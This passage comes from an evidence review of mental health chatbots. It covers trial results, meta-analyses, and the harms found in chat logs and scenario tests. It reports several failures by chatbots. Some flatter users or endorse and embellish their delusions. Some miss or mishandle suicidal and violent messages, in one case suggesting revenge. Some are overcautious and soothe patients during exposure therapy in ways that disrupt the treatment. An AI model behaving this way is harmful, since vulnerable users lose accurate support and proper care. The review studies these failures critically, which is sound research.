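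It is harder to say whether either product worked, because no group went without help. McFadyen and colleagues point out that symptoms fell more than they usually do on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may slow people's improvement, and some of the fall was probably regression to the mean. The average workbook user looked at the material for 16 minutes in six weeks, though about a tenth also printed it. So little reading seems unlikely to have produced most of a 2.7-point fall in depression scores.

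The company's researchers also found that, within the app group, users who did more "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and then chooses an exercise, had larger improvements in anxiety. Since users chose whether to do these sessions, more motivated people may have done more of them. Limbic could test whether the sessions help by randomly assigning some users to an app without them.

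#### Amanda and the writing task

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison for relationship problems. Amanda is OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to act as a relationship therapist, ask one question at a time and hold back advice until the user has explored the problem. The researchers analyzed data from 258 people, of whom 130 had a single conversation with Amanda. The other 128 wrote about a recent argument with their partner and then considered how a neutral person would see it.

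The paper reports that the two groups, taken together, improved over time on 13 of 14 outcomes, including relationship satisfaction and well-being. People had signed up because of a current problem with their partner, and such problems often ease within two weeks. The trial had no group that did neither task, so it can't show that Amanda or the writing task caused the improvement.

Only two outcomes showed any statistically significant difference between the groups:

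- **Withdrawing from arguments.** Immediately after the session, Amanda's users were less likely to describe a pattern in which the partner raises a problem and they avoid it. Two weeks later, the difference was no longer significant.
- **Distress about the problem.** The writing group was less distressed on average, but it had been less distressed before the session too (3.50 compared with 3.92 on a scale from 0 to 6). The change over time did not differ significantly.

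The second result therefore says nothing about either treatment. The first could easily be chance, since the researchers tested 14 outcomes.

Users rated Amanda highly, with an average alliance score of 4.75 out of 6, but they did no better than people who wrote alone. The researchers excluded anyone who broke off the conversation or couldn't start it. People who disliked Amanda were more likely to leave, so the comparison may make the chatbot look more effective than it was.

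### Purpose-built chatbots compared with general-purpose ones

Kuta and colleagues tested ChatMind, a chatbot that uses solution-focused therapy, in which the user looks for a small step that would improve their situation. They recruited 185 adults and analyzed data from 147. They asked one group to complete nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks, and another to have nine conversations with ChatGPT over the same period about whatever was bothering them. A third group only filled in questionnaires until it got access to ChatMind.

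| Compared with questionnaires only | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points lower, d = 0.47 | 2.47 points lower, d = 0.44 |
| Depression's effect on daily life | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Well-being | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 scores more than questionnaires alone, but neither result is secure. ChatMind's corrected p-value of 0.046 came from one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction and so halve the p-value. Two-sided tests would have given about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. ChatGPT's result came from an unplanned comparison with no correction.

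PHQ-9 results differed by only 0.19 points between ChatMind and ChatGPT, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. More people kept to the schedule with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). Kuta and colleagues think this may be partly because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. The trial gives buyers no evidence that ChatMind relieves depression better than ChatGPT, which many people already have.

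A smaller trial had a different result. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, assigned 60 Afghan women to three groups. The first talked with GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma. The second talked with GPT-4 without these instructions, and the third was on a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the first group than in the other two.

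If this finding is right, a paragraph of instructions can matter more than Kuta's result suggests, at least for women living under severe restrictions. But the trial probably overestimates the effect, because each group had only about 20 people. It also compared two styles of conversation, without adding a course of therapy.

### A chatbot compared with group therapy

In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to one of three groups for 12 weeks in 2025. One group used Kai, a chatbot on ordinary messaging apps, another attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with licensed psychologists, and the third was on a waiting list.

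| Kai's advantage after 12 weeks | Over group therapy | Over waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.17 points (95% CI 1.67 to 2.67) | 2.15 points (1.65 to 2.65) |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | No difference after adjustment | 1.99 points (1.35 to 2.63) |
| Post-traumatic stress | No difference | No difference |

The chatbot Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but its advantage over group therapy was almost the same as its advantage over waiting, because group therapy did not reduce anxiety in this trial. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) confirms that the group therapy and waiting-list students did not differ significantly on anxiety. Kai's advantage over group therapy is therefore not evidence that a chatbot can replace a treatment that works.

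It isn't clear why group therapy failed. Shoshani suggests that a weekly session may have been too little during a long period of national stress. The students also had several kinds of distress, so a general group course may have suited few of them. Individual cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety would have been a harder test for the chatbot.

HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, reports that among students who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9% of Kai users fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. A gap of more than 40 percentage points is surprising when the average scores differed by about 2 points. The trial recruited students with mild to moderate distress, so many may have started just above the threshold, where a small improvement would take them below it.

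Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, and the students rated all their own symptoms. Many students had stopped responding by the follow-up three months later, so the trial is weaker evidence about lasting benefit. According to Dolan, Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy, whereas Mindsurf users attended more therapy. The Kai trial measured intentions among students and the Mindsurf trial measured attendance among women with more barriers to care, so both findings could be right. A health service would need to measure attendance among its own patients.

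As in the Mindsurf trial, the chatbot was only one part of the product. Kai also provides journaling tools, guided exercises and daily emotional check-ins. The investigators see its likely role as an "adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

### The people behind the chatbots

In several trials, the treatment included human staff whom users rarely saw. Clinicians monitored Therabot's responses during its trial. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai's software alerts a round-the-clock support team when it detects acute distress. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a 2023 Chinese trial of the chatbot Emohaa in which human moderators watched conversations and reviewed the ones that software had flagged.

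Researchers have good ethical reasons to have a clinician follow up after a worrying message, but the trial then can't show what would have happened without the clinician. Any good results come from the chatbot and its staff together. If a company sells the same chatbot to a million people without such a team, it is selling a version that the trial did not test.

Limbic's trial came closer to unsupervised use, although clinicians reviewed weekly reports of health problems. Its researchers excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and the researchers who tested Amanda excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts. A low number of emergencies in these trials is therefore partly due to who could take part.

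### What the meta-analyses add

*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a widely cited meta-analysis, covers 18 trials from 2016 to 2024 with 3,477 participants. It reports effect sizes of 0.26 for depression (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.34) and 0.19 for anxiety (0.09 to 0.29), both small and in the chatbots' favor. The largest trial had 1,489 participants, more than 40% of the total, so the averages may depend heavily on it.

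*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) adds that in the same meta-analysis the benefit peaked at about eight weeks and no substantial effect remained at three months. Only two of the 18 trials seem to have followed participants for three months, which is too few to show whether the benefits of chatbots fade. Mindsurf's effect on depression lasted six months in a trial with more than half as many participants as the whole meta-analysis.

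A newer meta-analysis includes only chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an average effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies with 1,301 participants. About two-thirds of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction of any particular chatbot's effect.

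For anxiety, the same researchers found an effect of 0.03 in eight studies with 1,161 participants. The confidence interval, from 0.15 in the chatbots' favor to 0.09 against them, is consistent with a trivial benefit at most. This conflicts with the 18-trial estimate and even more with the result for Kai. Kai and Mindsurf reduced anxiety, but they were compared with waiting lists and were part of larger programs. A maker that has shown an effect on depression therefore shouldn't assume that its chatbot also helps with anxiety.

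The type of chatbot also matters, though the evidence is thin. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found that chatbots that choose from stored replies helped adolescents and young adults most consistently. Results were more variable for chatbots that compose their own replies. These chatbots were also newer, and the review found that effects depended on the comparison group and the participants, so the trials may have differed in more than the software.

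Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, criticize earlier reviews for combining different age groups, products and comparison groups. The criticism is fair, because averaging the results of a scripted chatbot tested against an e-book and a language model tested against a waiting list gives a figure that describes neither. There is also little evidence to pool on chatbots built on language models. According to a review cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, only 16% of them had been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy.

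### The trials beside those of digital therapeutics

The first row of this table describes the trials that makers of digital therapeutics typically bring to the FDA.

| Trial | Comparison group | Participants | Blinding | Length | Attention to harm | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical digital therapeutic | Sham or other active control | Patients with the disorder | Participants should not recognize the sham | 6 weeks for Rejoyn, 16 for Motivista, then about 4 of follow-up | Adverse events counted | Usually the maker |
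| Therabot | Waiting list | 210 adults in three diagnostic groups | None | 4 weeks, follow-up at 8 | Clinicians monitored replies | Its developers |
| Mindsurf | Waiting list | 1,964 women with at least mild distress | None | 6 months | Rates of severe symptoms | Independent economists |
| Flourish | Waiting list | 486 students | None | 6 weeks | Average symptom scores | Company staff, with outside data collection |
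| Limbic Care | Workbook with the same content | 540 adults with symptoms | None | 6 weeks | Weekly question about health problems | Company researchers |
| Amanda | Writing task | 258 adults with a relationship problem | None | One session, follow-up at 2 weeks | Researchers checked transcripts | Its developers |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT, and a waiting list | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | None | 3 weeks | No adverse events reported | University team, recruiting partly through the parent company's app |
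| Kai | Group therapy, and a waiting list | 995 distressed students | None | 12 weeks, follow-up 3 months later | Alerts to a human team | Team led by the company's chief psychologist |

The comparison groups in the seven chatbot trials are now a larger weakness than the trials' size. None of the trials used a sham, and in all of them the participants knew what they were getting and rated their own symptoms. Four of the seven had more participants than the Motivista trial, and Mindsurf's trial lasted longer than Motivista's.

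Harm reporting is also uneven. Limbic asked every participant each week about new physical or mental health problems, and 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one. Without the workbook group, readers could not tell whether 37% was unusually high for a six-week period. In Amanda's trial, coders found three moments in the transcripts that called for a question about safety. The chatbot asked one only once, and questionnaires would have missed the two omissions.

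Together, the trials indicate that adults with mild to moderate symptoms who volunteer for a program that includes a chatbot will probably be somewhat less depressed after a few weeks than if they had waited. A reasonable estimate of the benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9. That could be worthwhile for a cheap product used while people wait for care, and the Mindsurf trial suggests the benefit can last.

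The same trials don't show that the conversation produces the benefit. Limbic's trial, the fairest test of this, found no advantage over a workbook. The seven trials also give little support to claims that a company's chatbot works better than ChatGPT, and none to claims that it can replace individual therapy or treat post-traumatic stress. Six of the trials admitted only people aged 18 or over, and the seventh recruited undergraduates, so a company that wants to offer its chatbot to 14-year-olds can't rely on any of them.

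## How chatbot support causes harm

The chatbot trials report average symptom scores but little about harm. Most of what researchers know about harm comes from surveys, case reports, users' transcripts and tests of chatbots' replies. Many of the harms these sources describe come from the same qualities that lead users to report an alliance with a chatbot. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* similarly links harm to the features that make chatbots accessible and engaging.

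| Quality of the chatbot | How it can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees readily | The user feels understood | It confirms a false or harmful belief |
| It is always available | Someone gets comfort at 3 a.m. | The user asks for reassurance all night |
| It expresses affection | A lonely user opens up | The user becomes attached and sees fewer people |
| It soothes distress | A panicking user calms down | It interrupts treatment that requires some distress |

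### The range of harms

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest overview and covers 119 papers. It lists 22 types of harm in five groups, drawn from the 32 conceptual papers, which discuss harms without collecting new data.

| Group | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and psychological | Worse suicidal thinking or delusions, manipulation | Conceptual papers and a few cases |
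| Relational and behavioral | Emotional dependence, withdrawal from people | Correlations and interviews |
| Cognitive and educational | Weaker independent thinking | Correlations and a few experiments |
| Failures in the chatbot's replies | False information, bias, sycophancy | Tests with written scenarios |
| Governance and privacy | Leaked health data, sudden shutdown of a service | Conceptual papers |

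Privacy came up most often, in 13 of the 32 papers, followed by false information and bias with 12 each. These counts reflect what researchers worry about rather than how often each harm occurs. Diel and colleagues state that the rates of these harms and their effects on users remain unclear.

Of the 29 papers on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots' replies to written scenarios. Such a test can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not whether a real user would follow it. The reviewers also left out papers about benefits, so their list can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Torous, one of the reviewers, has noted that researchers have no standard methods for measuring these harms, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

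### Agreement without challenge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that take their side.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people got advice about a personal conflict. Those who talked with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked with a less agreeable one. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain the difference. Participants nevertheless trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that relies on user ratings to improve its chatbot could therefore make it more harmful without realizing it.

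Training a chatbot to be warm can similarly make it less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give friendlier replies, then asked them factual and medical questions. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

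The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and accuracy mostly did not fall. Warmth is therefore a more likely cause of the errors than the extra training. All five models are now old, and the questions had clear right answers, unlike most questions about a marriage or a low mood. Still, the result is a concern for developers of mental health chatbots, who want their products to sound kind and whose users are often sad.

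#### Disagreement and repair in therapy

A human therapist's alliance with a patient includes disagreement, because the two have to agree on goals and tasks that the patient may at first resist. Suppose a woman stopped driving after a panic attack at the wheel and says she feels much better taking the bus. A sycophantic chatbot might congratulate her on finding a solution. A therapist would sympathize, then point out that taking the bus keeps her afraid of driving and suggest that she try driving around the block.

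A client who is afraid of driving may be annoyed when her therapist asks her to try it, and she may come late to the next session. Therapists call this strain a rupture in the alliance. A good therapist notices it, asks about it, admits any mistake and works out a smaller step with her, such as sitting in the parked car. She makes progress with driving and also learns that a relationship can survive a disagreement. A chatbot that gives in at the first sign of annoyance may keep her high rating, but she still won't be driving.

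#### Reassurance that feeds worry

Reassurance can make an anxiety disorder worse even when every reply is accurate. A man with obsessive worries about his health asks a chatbot whether his headache could be a brain tumor. It replies, correctly, that a tumor is very unlikely, and he feels better for ten minutes. Because asking brought relief, he learns to ask again whenever the worry returns, and he never finds out that the worry would have faded without an answer.

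Some disorders lead people to ask the same kind of question over and over. Friends eventually tire of answering, and a therapist would recognize the questions as part of the disorder and agree with the person on a way to resist asking. A chatbot will answer the fortieth question as readily as the first, and a reviewer who read any single reply would find nothing wrong with it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes other harms, such as disrupted sleep and compulsive use, that can build up over days or weeks without an overtly unsafe message.

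#### Delusions

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose that a vulnerable user and a sycophantic chatbot can strengthen such a belief together. In their account, the user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as plausible and adds invented details, and the user comes back more convinced.

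*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, using a language model to label the messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

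If a developer corrects sycophancy by making a chatbot contradict its users, its replies to people with delusions can still be unsafe. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents criteria, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replying to someone with psychosis. Under these criteria, a safe reply suggests professional help without endorsing the delusion, challenging it or labeling it as a symptom. If a man writes that his neighbors can read his thoughts, the chatbot could acknowledge that he sounds frightened and encourage him to see a doctor.

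Some newer models do much better with delusions. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had current models write the next reply to excerpts from the chats of 18 harmed users. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original chats, produced delusional content in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. Delusional content includes a model's claims to be conscious as well as its endorsements of the user's beliefs.

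Progress has been uneven, however, and a buyer can't assume that a newer or larger model is safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced such content in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% versus 13.6%). One Qwen model's reasoning text often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

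The test is limited because an AI model scored the replies, and its labels agreed only moderately well with human labels. The new models also had to continue conversations that another chatbot had already taken in a bad direction, and they might have done better if they had handled those conversations from the start.

### Dependence and withdrawal from people

Some users come to rely on a chatbot so heavily that they neglect sleep, work or friends. Diel and colleagues found 36 papers on dependence, most of them surveys at a single point in time. People who reported more dependence also tended to report more loneliness, depression and anxiety.

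Two studies that followed people over time suggest that troubled people turn to chatbots. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended up with worse psychosocial outcomes and more dependence, but they may have differed from the others from the start. A study of 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. However, it measured the adolescents only twice and could have missed a slower effect.

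A chatbot's design can increase users' attachment to it. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people randomly assigned to warmer versions became more attached, with no gain in emotional health. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to declare love.

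Attachment also makes users vulnerable to business decisions. When the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who described the loss much as people describe a death. Some tried to recreate their companion in another chatbot. A therapist who closes a practice normally prepares patients for the end of treatment and refers them elsewhere.

It is unclear how many people become harmfully dependent on chatbots. One survey in the review by Diel and colleagues classified 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, but nobody has checked such questionnaires against clinical interviews. Many adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and some don't separate emotional attachment from using a chatbot for schoolwork. A lonely man who talks with a chatbot every evening could be avoiding people or coping well with having few people to talk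 to.

### Missed and mishandled crises

A chatbot can fail in a crisis by not recognizing it or by replying badly. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the 19 users' chat logs. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain after 66.2% of these messages, but discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help after only 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

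Replies to violent thoughts were worse. The chatbots discouraged violence in about a sixth of cases and encouraged it in either a sixth or a third (the paper gives both figures). One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards.

Chatbots' agreement and warmth also contribute to these failures. Someone who feels hopeless wants to be understood, and a reply that treats the hopelessness as reasonable may feel more understanding than one that questions it. A therapist can acknowledge the pain, ask directly about plans and means, and contact someone else if the danger is immediate.

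Long conversations increase the risk. *DelusionEval* found that adding 350 earlier messages to a conversation raised failures to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Many tests use a fresh conversation with a single alarming message, so they probably underestimate the danger to someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for weeks.

#### Stigma and poor clinical judgment

In an influential earlier study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues asked models about fictional people with different conditions. The models' answers showed stigma, such as reluctance to work closely with the person. According to Reese and colleagues, a psychiatrist also helped the team write messages that showed suicidal thinking, hallucinations, delusions, mania or obsessive compulsive disorder. GPT-4o judged whether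 each reply was appropriate, and two people checked its judgments.

Some of the messages expressed danger only indirectly. In one, a person who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots listed bridges. A tourist could ask the same question harmlessly, so a chatbot has to connect it to the job loss to detect the danger.

The study shows how models behaved in early 2025, and its results shouldn't be applied to current products without a new test. The replay test suggests that newer models respond better to crises. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original chats and 13.2% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. More than a third of GPT-5.4's relevant replies still contained no discouragement. The replay test did not measure stigma, so it can't show whether newer models are less stigmatizing.

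Diel and colleagues' review describes similar problems in other scenario tests. Chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when someone asked about suicide, but they rated some cases as more or less severe than professionals did. Overestimating risk can also do harm, for example by frightening someone away from talking about a passing thought of death.

### When caution interrupts treatment

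A chatbot can also harm a patient by being too protective. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested this with prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients repeatedly recount a traumatic memory in detail. By continuing despite their distress, they learn that they can bear the memory. A therapist who calms them too soon can teach them that the memory is dangerous.

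The researchers gave four language models 250 moments from synthetic therapy conversations and asked each model to write the therapist's next reply. They also gave the models 146 cognitive behavioral therapy exercises in questioning negative thoughts, and 29 versions of such exercises with added signs of distress. Three other AI models scored the replies, producing more than 5,000 judgments. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for the 175 exposure scenarios in which the patient showed signs of getting worse.

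| Model | Acknowledged distress | Appropriate as therapy | Followed the treatment protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Nearly every reply sounded caring, including those that would have disrupted the treatment. In one scenario, a patient was reliving a car crash. The reference reply only asked for a distress rating, which keeps the patient in the memory. Qwen told the patient to breathe slowly and remember that the room was safe. Gemini did much the same and also suggested calling emergency services if necessary.

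Gemini mistook memories for current events in 49 cases. In one, it told a patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow instructions from the authorities on the scene. Between 34% and 42% of replies from Claude, Qwen and Gemini contained the phrase "you are safe", which is kind in most conversations but works against this treatment.

The paper attributes the failures to safety training, which rewards models for soothing people and offering crisis resources. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare the same model with and without such training. The models may instead have lacked knowledge of exposure therapy. The results for cognitive behavioral therapy also suggest more than one cause. Qwen and Gemini handled the more distressing exercises well, while the judges found added safety messages in 31% of Claude's replies. In some of those exercises, the patient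 had just mentioned thoughts of self-harm, which many human therapists would also have asked about.

The scores are uncertain. No clinician rated the replies, and the AI judges' average scores for appropriateness ranged from 0.52 for the strictest to 0.90 for the most lenient. The paper's most dramatic claim, that performance collapses when patients are at imminent risk, is based on six scenarios. The paper gives two different scores for Claude's appropriateness in those scenarios, 0.72 and 0.33.

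The study shows that a caring tone is a poor guide to whether a reply suits the treatment. It also shows why developers can't solve the crisis problem by making a chatbot more cautious in every conversation. A patient describing an assault during exposure therapy needs a different reply from someone describing one that is happening now, even though their words may be almost the same.

### Cases of psychosis

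The largest clinical case series comes from Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients appeared to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

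Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give the rate of harm, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and so missed some cases, and nobody knows how many of the patients used one. The researchers also say the study does not document a direct causal link.

Individual case reports provide more detail and show how hard it is to assign blame. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who developed delusions during immersive chatbot use and came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she was also short of sleep, taking prescribed stimulants and prone to magical thinking. ChatGPT had warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, but her logs also showed it reflecting her delusions.

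Her psychosis returned three months later. When doctors suspect that a drug causes a side effect, their suspicion grows if the effect recurs after the patient takes the drug again. She had continued her immersive chatbot use, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants. Any of these, or the combination, could have caused the relapse.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s, treated in London, whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attributed the episode to substance use, so the chatbot probably made an existing illness harder to treat. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had psychosis when he was referred for treatment. He improved little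 after six weeks on medication while spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that case reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair summary, but the case reports and transcripts together make reinforcement likely enough that developers should design against it without waiting for proof.

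### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first group amounts to about 1.2 million people. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* puts the second group at 560,000.

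Diel and colleagues caution that OpenAI's counts of people in distress while using ChatGPT come from the company's own classifiers, which nobody outside it has verified. A classifier can mistake a novelist's research for suicidal intent and can miss a user who only hints at it. Even perfect counts would include people ChatGPT helped and people it had no effect on, so they show how many people a good or bad reply could affect.

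### Lawsuits and a letter from state attorneys general

The best-known cases involve two teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, had used ChatGPT. Both families sued. In November 2025 two legal organizations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general sent chatbot developers a letter demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

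OpenAI and Character.AI have announced safeguards. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT would become more empathetic, refer users to resources such as crisis hotlines and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. Character.AI said it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18.

The claims in the lawsuits are one side's allegations, and lawyers choose the most damaging excerpts from what may be thousands of messages. The transcripts can still be valuable because they may establish what a chatbot wrote, even if its influence on the user remains in dispute. A court ruling on whether a company is liable for a particular death would not show how often such deaths occur, or whether other users are alive because a chatbot persuaded them to seek help.

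### Why cases and user counts cannot show causation

Distressed people seek out chatbots, so chatbot users would have more mental health problems than other people even if chatbots had no effect. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 5,000 are severely distressed. Half of them use a chatbot for support, compared with a tenth of the others. If 20% of distressed adults and 1% of the others have suicidal thoughts, whether or not they use a chatbot, then about 5% of chatbot users have suicidal thoughts, compared with about 1.5% of non-users.

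| | Chatbot users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Severely distressed | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Not severely distressed | 9,500 | 85,500 |
| Have suicidal thoughts | 595 (5.0%) | 1,355 (1.5%) |

The users are more than three times as likely to have suicidal thoughts, although the chatbot had no effect. A journalist who looked for suicidal people among its users would find hundreds.

It is also hard to tell whether chatbot use causes psychosis. Reese and colleagues cite an estimate that 6% of people have a psychotic experience at some point in their lives. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will coincidentally have their first one during a period of heavy chatbot use. Early psychosis can also cause sleeplessness, isolation and an intense interest in hidden meanings, all of which could lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot.

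A chatbot can make people worse even if they were already in distress when they began using it. If many users benefit slightly and a few are severely harmed, the average can still show improvement. Randomized trials can show whether chatbots cause common harms, but few are large enough to detect rare ones.

### How often patients get worse in psychotherapy

Some patients also deteriorate during human therapy, meaning their symptoms worsen by more than measurement error could explain. Estimates for adults usually range from 5% to 10%. In 2018 Cuijpers and colleagues combined trials that reported deterioration rates in psychotherapy for depression. The median rate was 4% among patients who received therapy and 11% in the control groups.

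Most patients who got worse in therapy may therefore have done so despite the treatment. Some therapists do harm their patients, for example by persisting with a method that isn't working, but the deterioration rate alone can't show how many.

A chatbot's deterioration rate also has to be compared with the rate among similar people who didn't use it. A rate of 8% over two months would be reassuring if 11% of similar people deteriorated without the chatbot, and alarming if only 4% did. The Mexican trial of Mindsurf had such a comparison and found less severe depression in the app group, although this net result could hide some users whom the app made worse. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a study in which 34.4% of conversations with character-based chatbots led to deterioration, but the users in that study were computer simulations, so the figure isn't comparable with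 the 5% to 10% for human patients.

An unsupervised chatbot would be less safe than a therapist even if the same proportion of people deteriorated with each, because a therapist can call a relative or arrange a hospital admission when a patient gets worse.

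## Testing for harm before release and monitoring it afterwards

The maker of an unsupervised chatbot may never find out that a user got worse, so it has to test the chatbot for dangerous behavior before release and monitor it afterwards. Tests without patients come first because they are cheap and cannot hurt anyone.

### Scripted prompts and simulated patients

In the simplest kind of test, researchers send a chatbot a fixed set of messages and experts rate the replies. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) put 500 counseling questions to nine language models. Two raters with psychiatric training gave the 4,500 replies an average of 4.89 out of 5 for safety and 4.03 for empathy. All nine models scored above 4.5 for safety, so the safety scores would do little to help a buyer choose between them.

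Averages can also hide rare failures. If 990 replies score 5 and ten score 1, the average is 4.96, yet any of those ten could endanger a life. Tests that focus on crises find more problems. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that a notable share of replies about suicide and self-harm were inappropriate or harmful, and that the models responded poorly to users who only hinted at danger.

People often reveal suicidal thoughts gradually, which a test that uses a single message can't reproduce. Many researchers therefore use simulated patients, which are language models instructed to play a person in distress. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) evaluated one such test, VERA-MH, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They are affiliated with Spring Health, which has its own chatbot.

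Clinicians wrote ten patient profiles that differ in suicide risk and in how openly the patient talks about it. A language model plays each patient in a conversation of up to 20 turns. A grader then checks whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks directly about suicidal thoughts, guides the user to human help, keeps the conversation supportive and respects the limits of an AI. The rating in each area depends on the worst thing the chatbot does, so good replies can't make up for a dangerous one.

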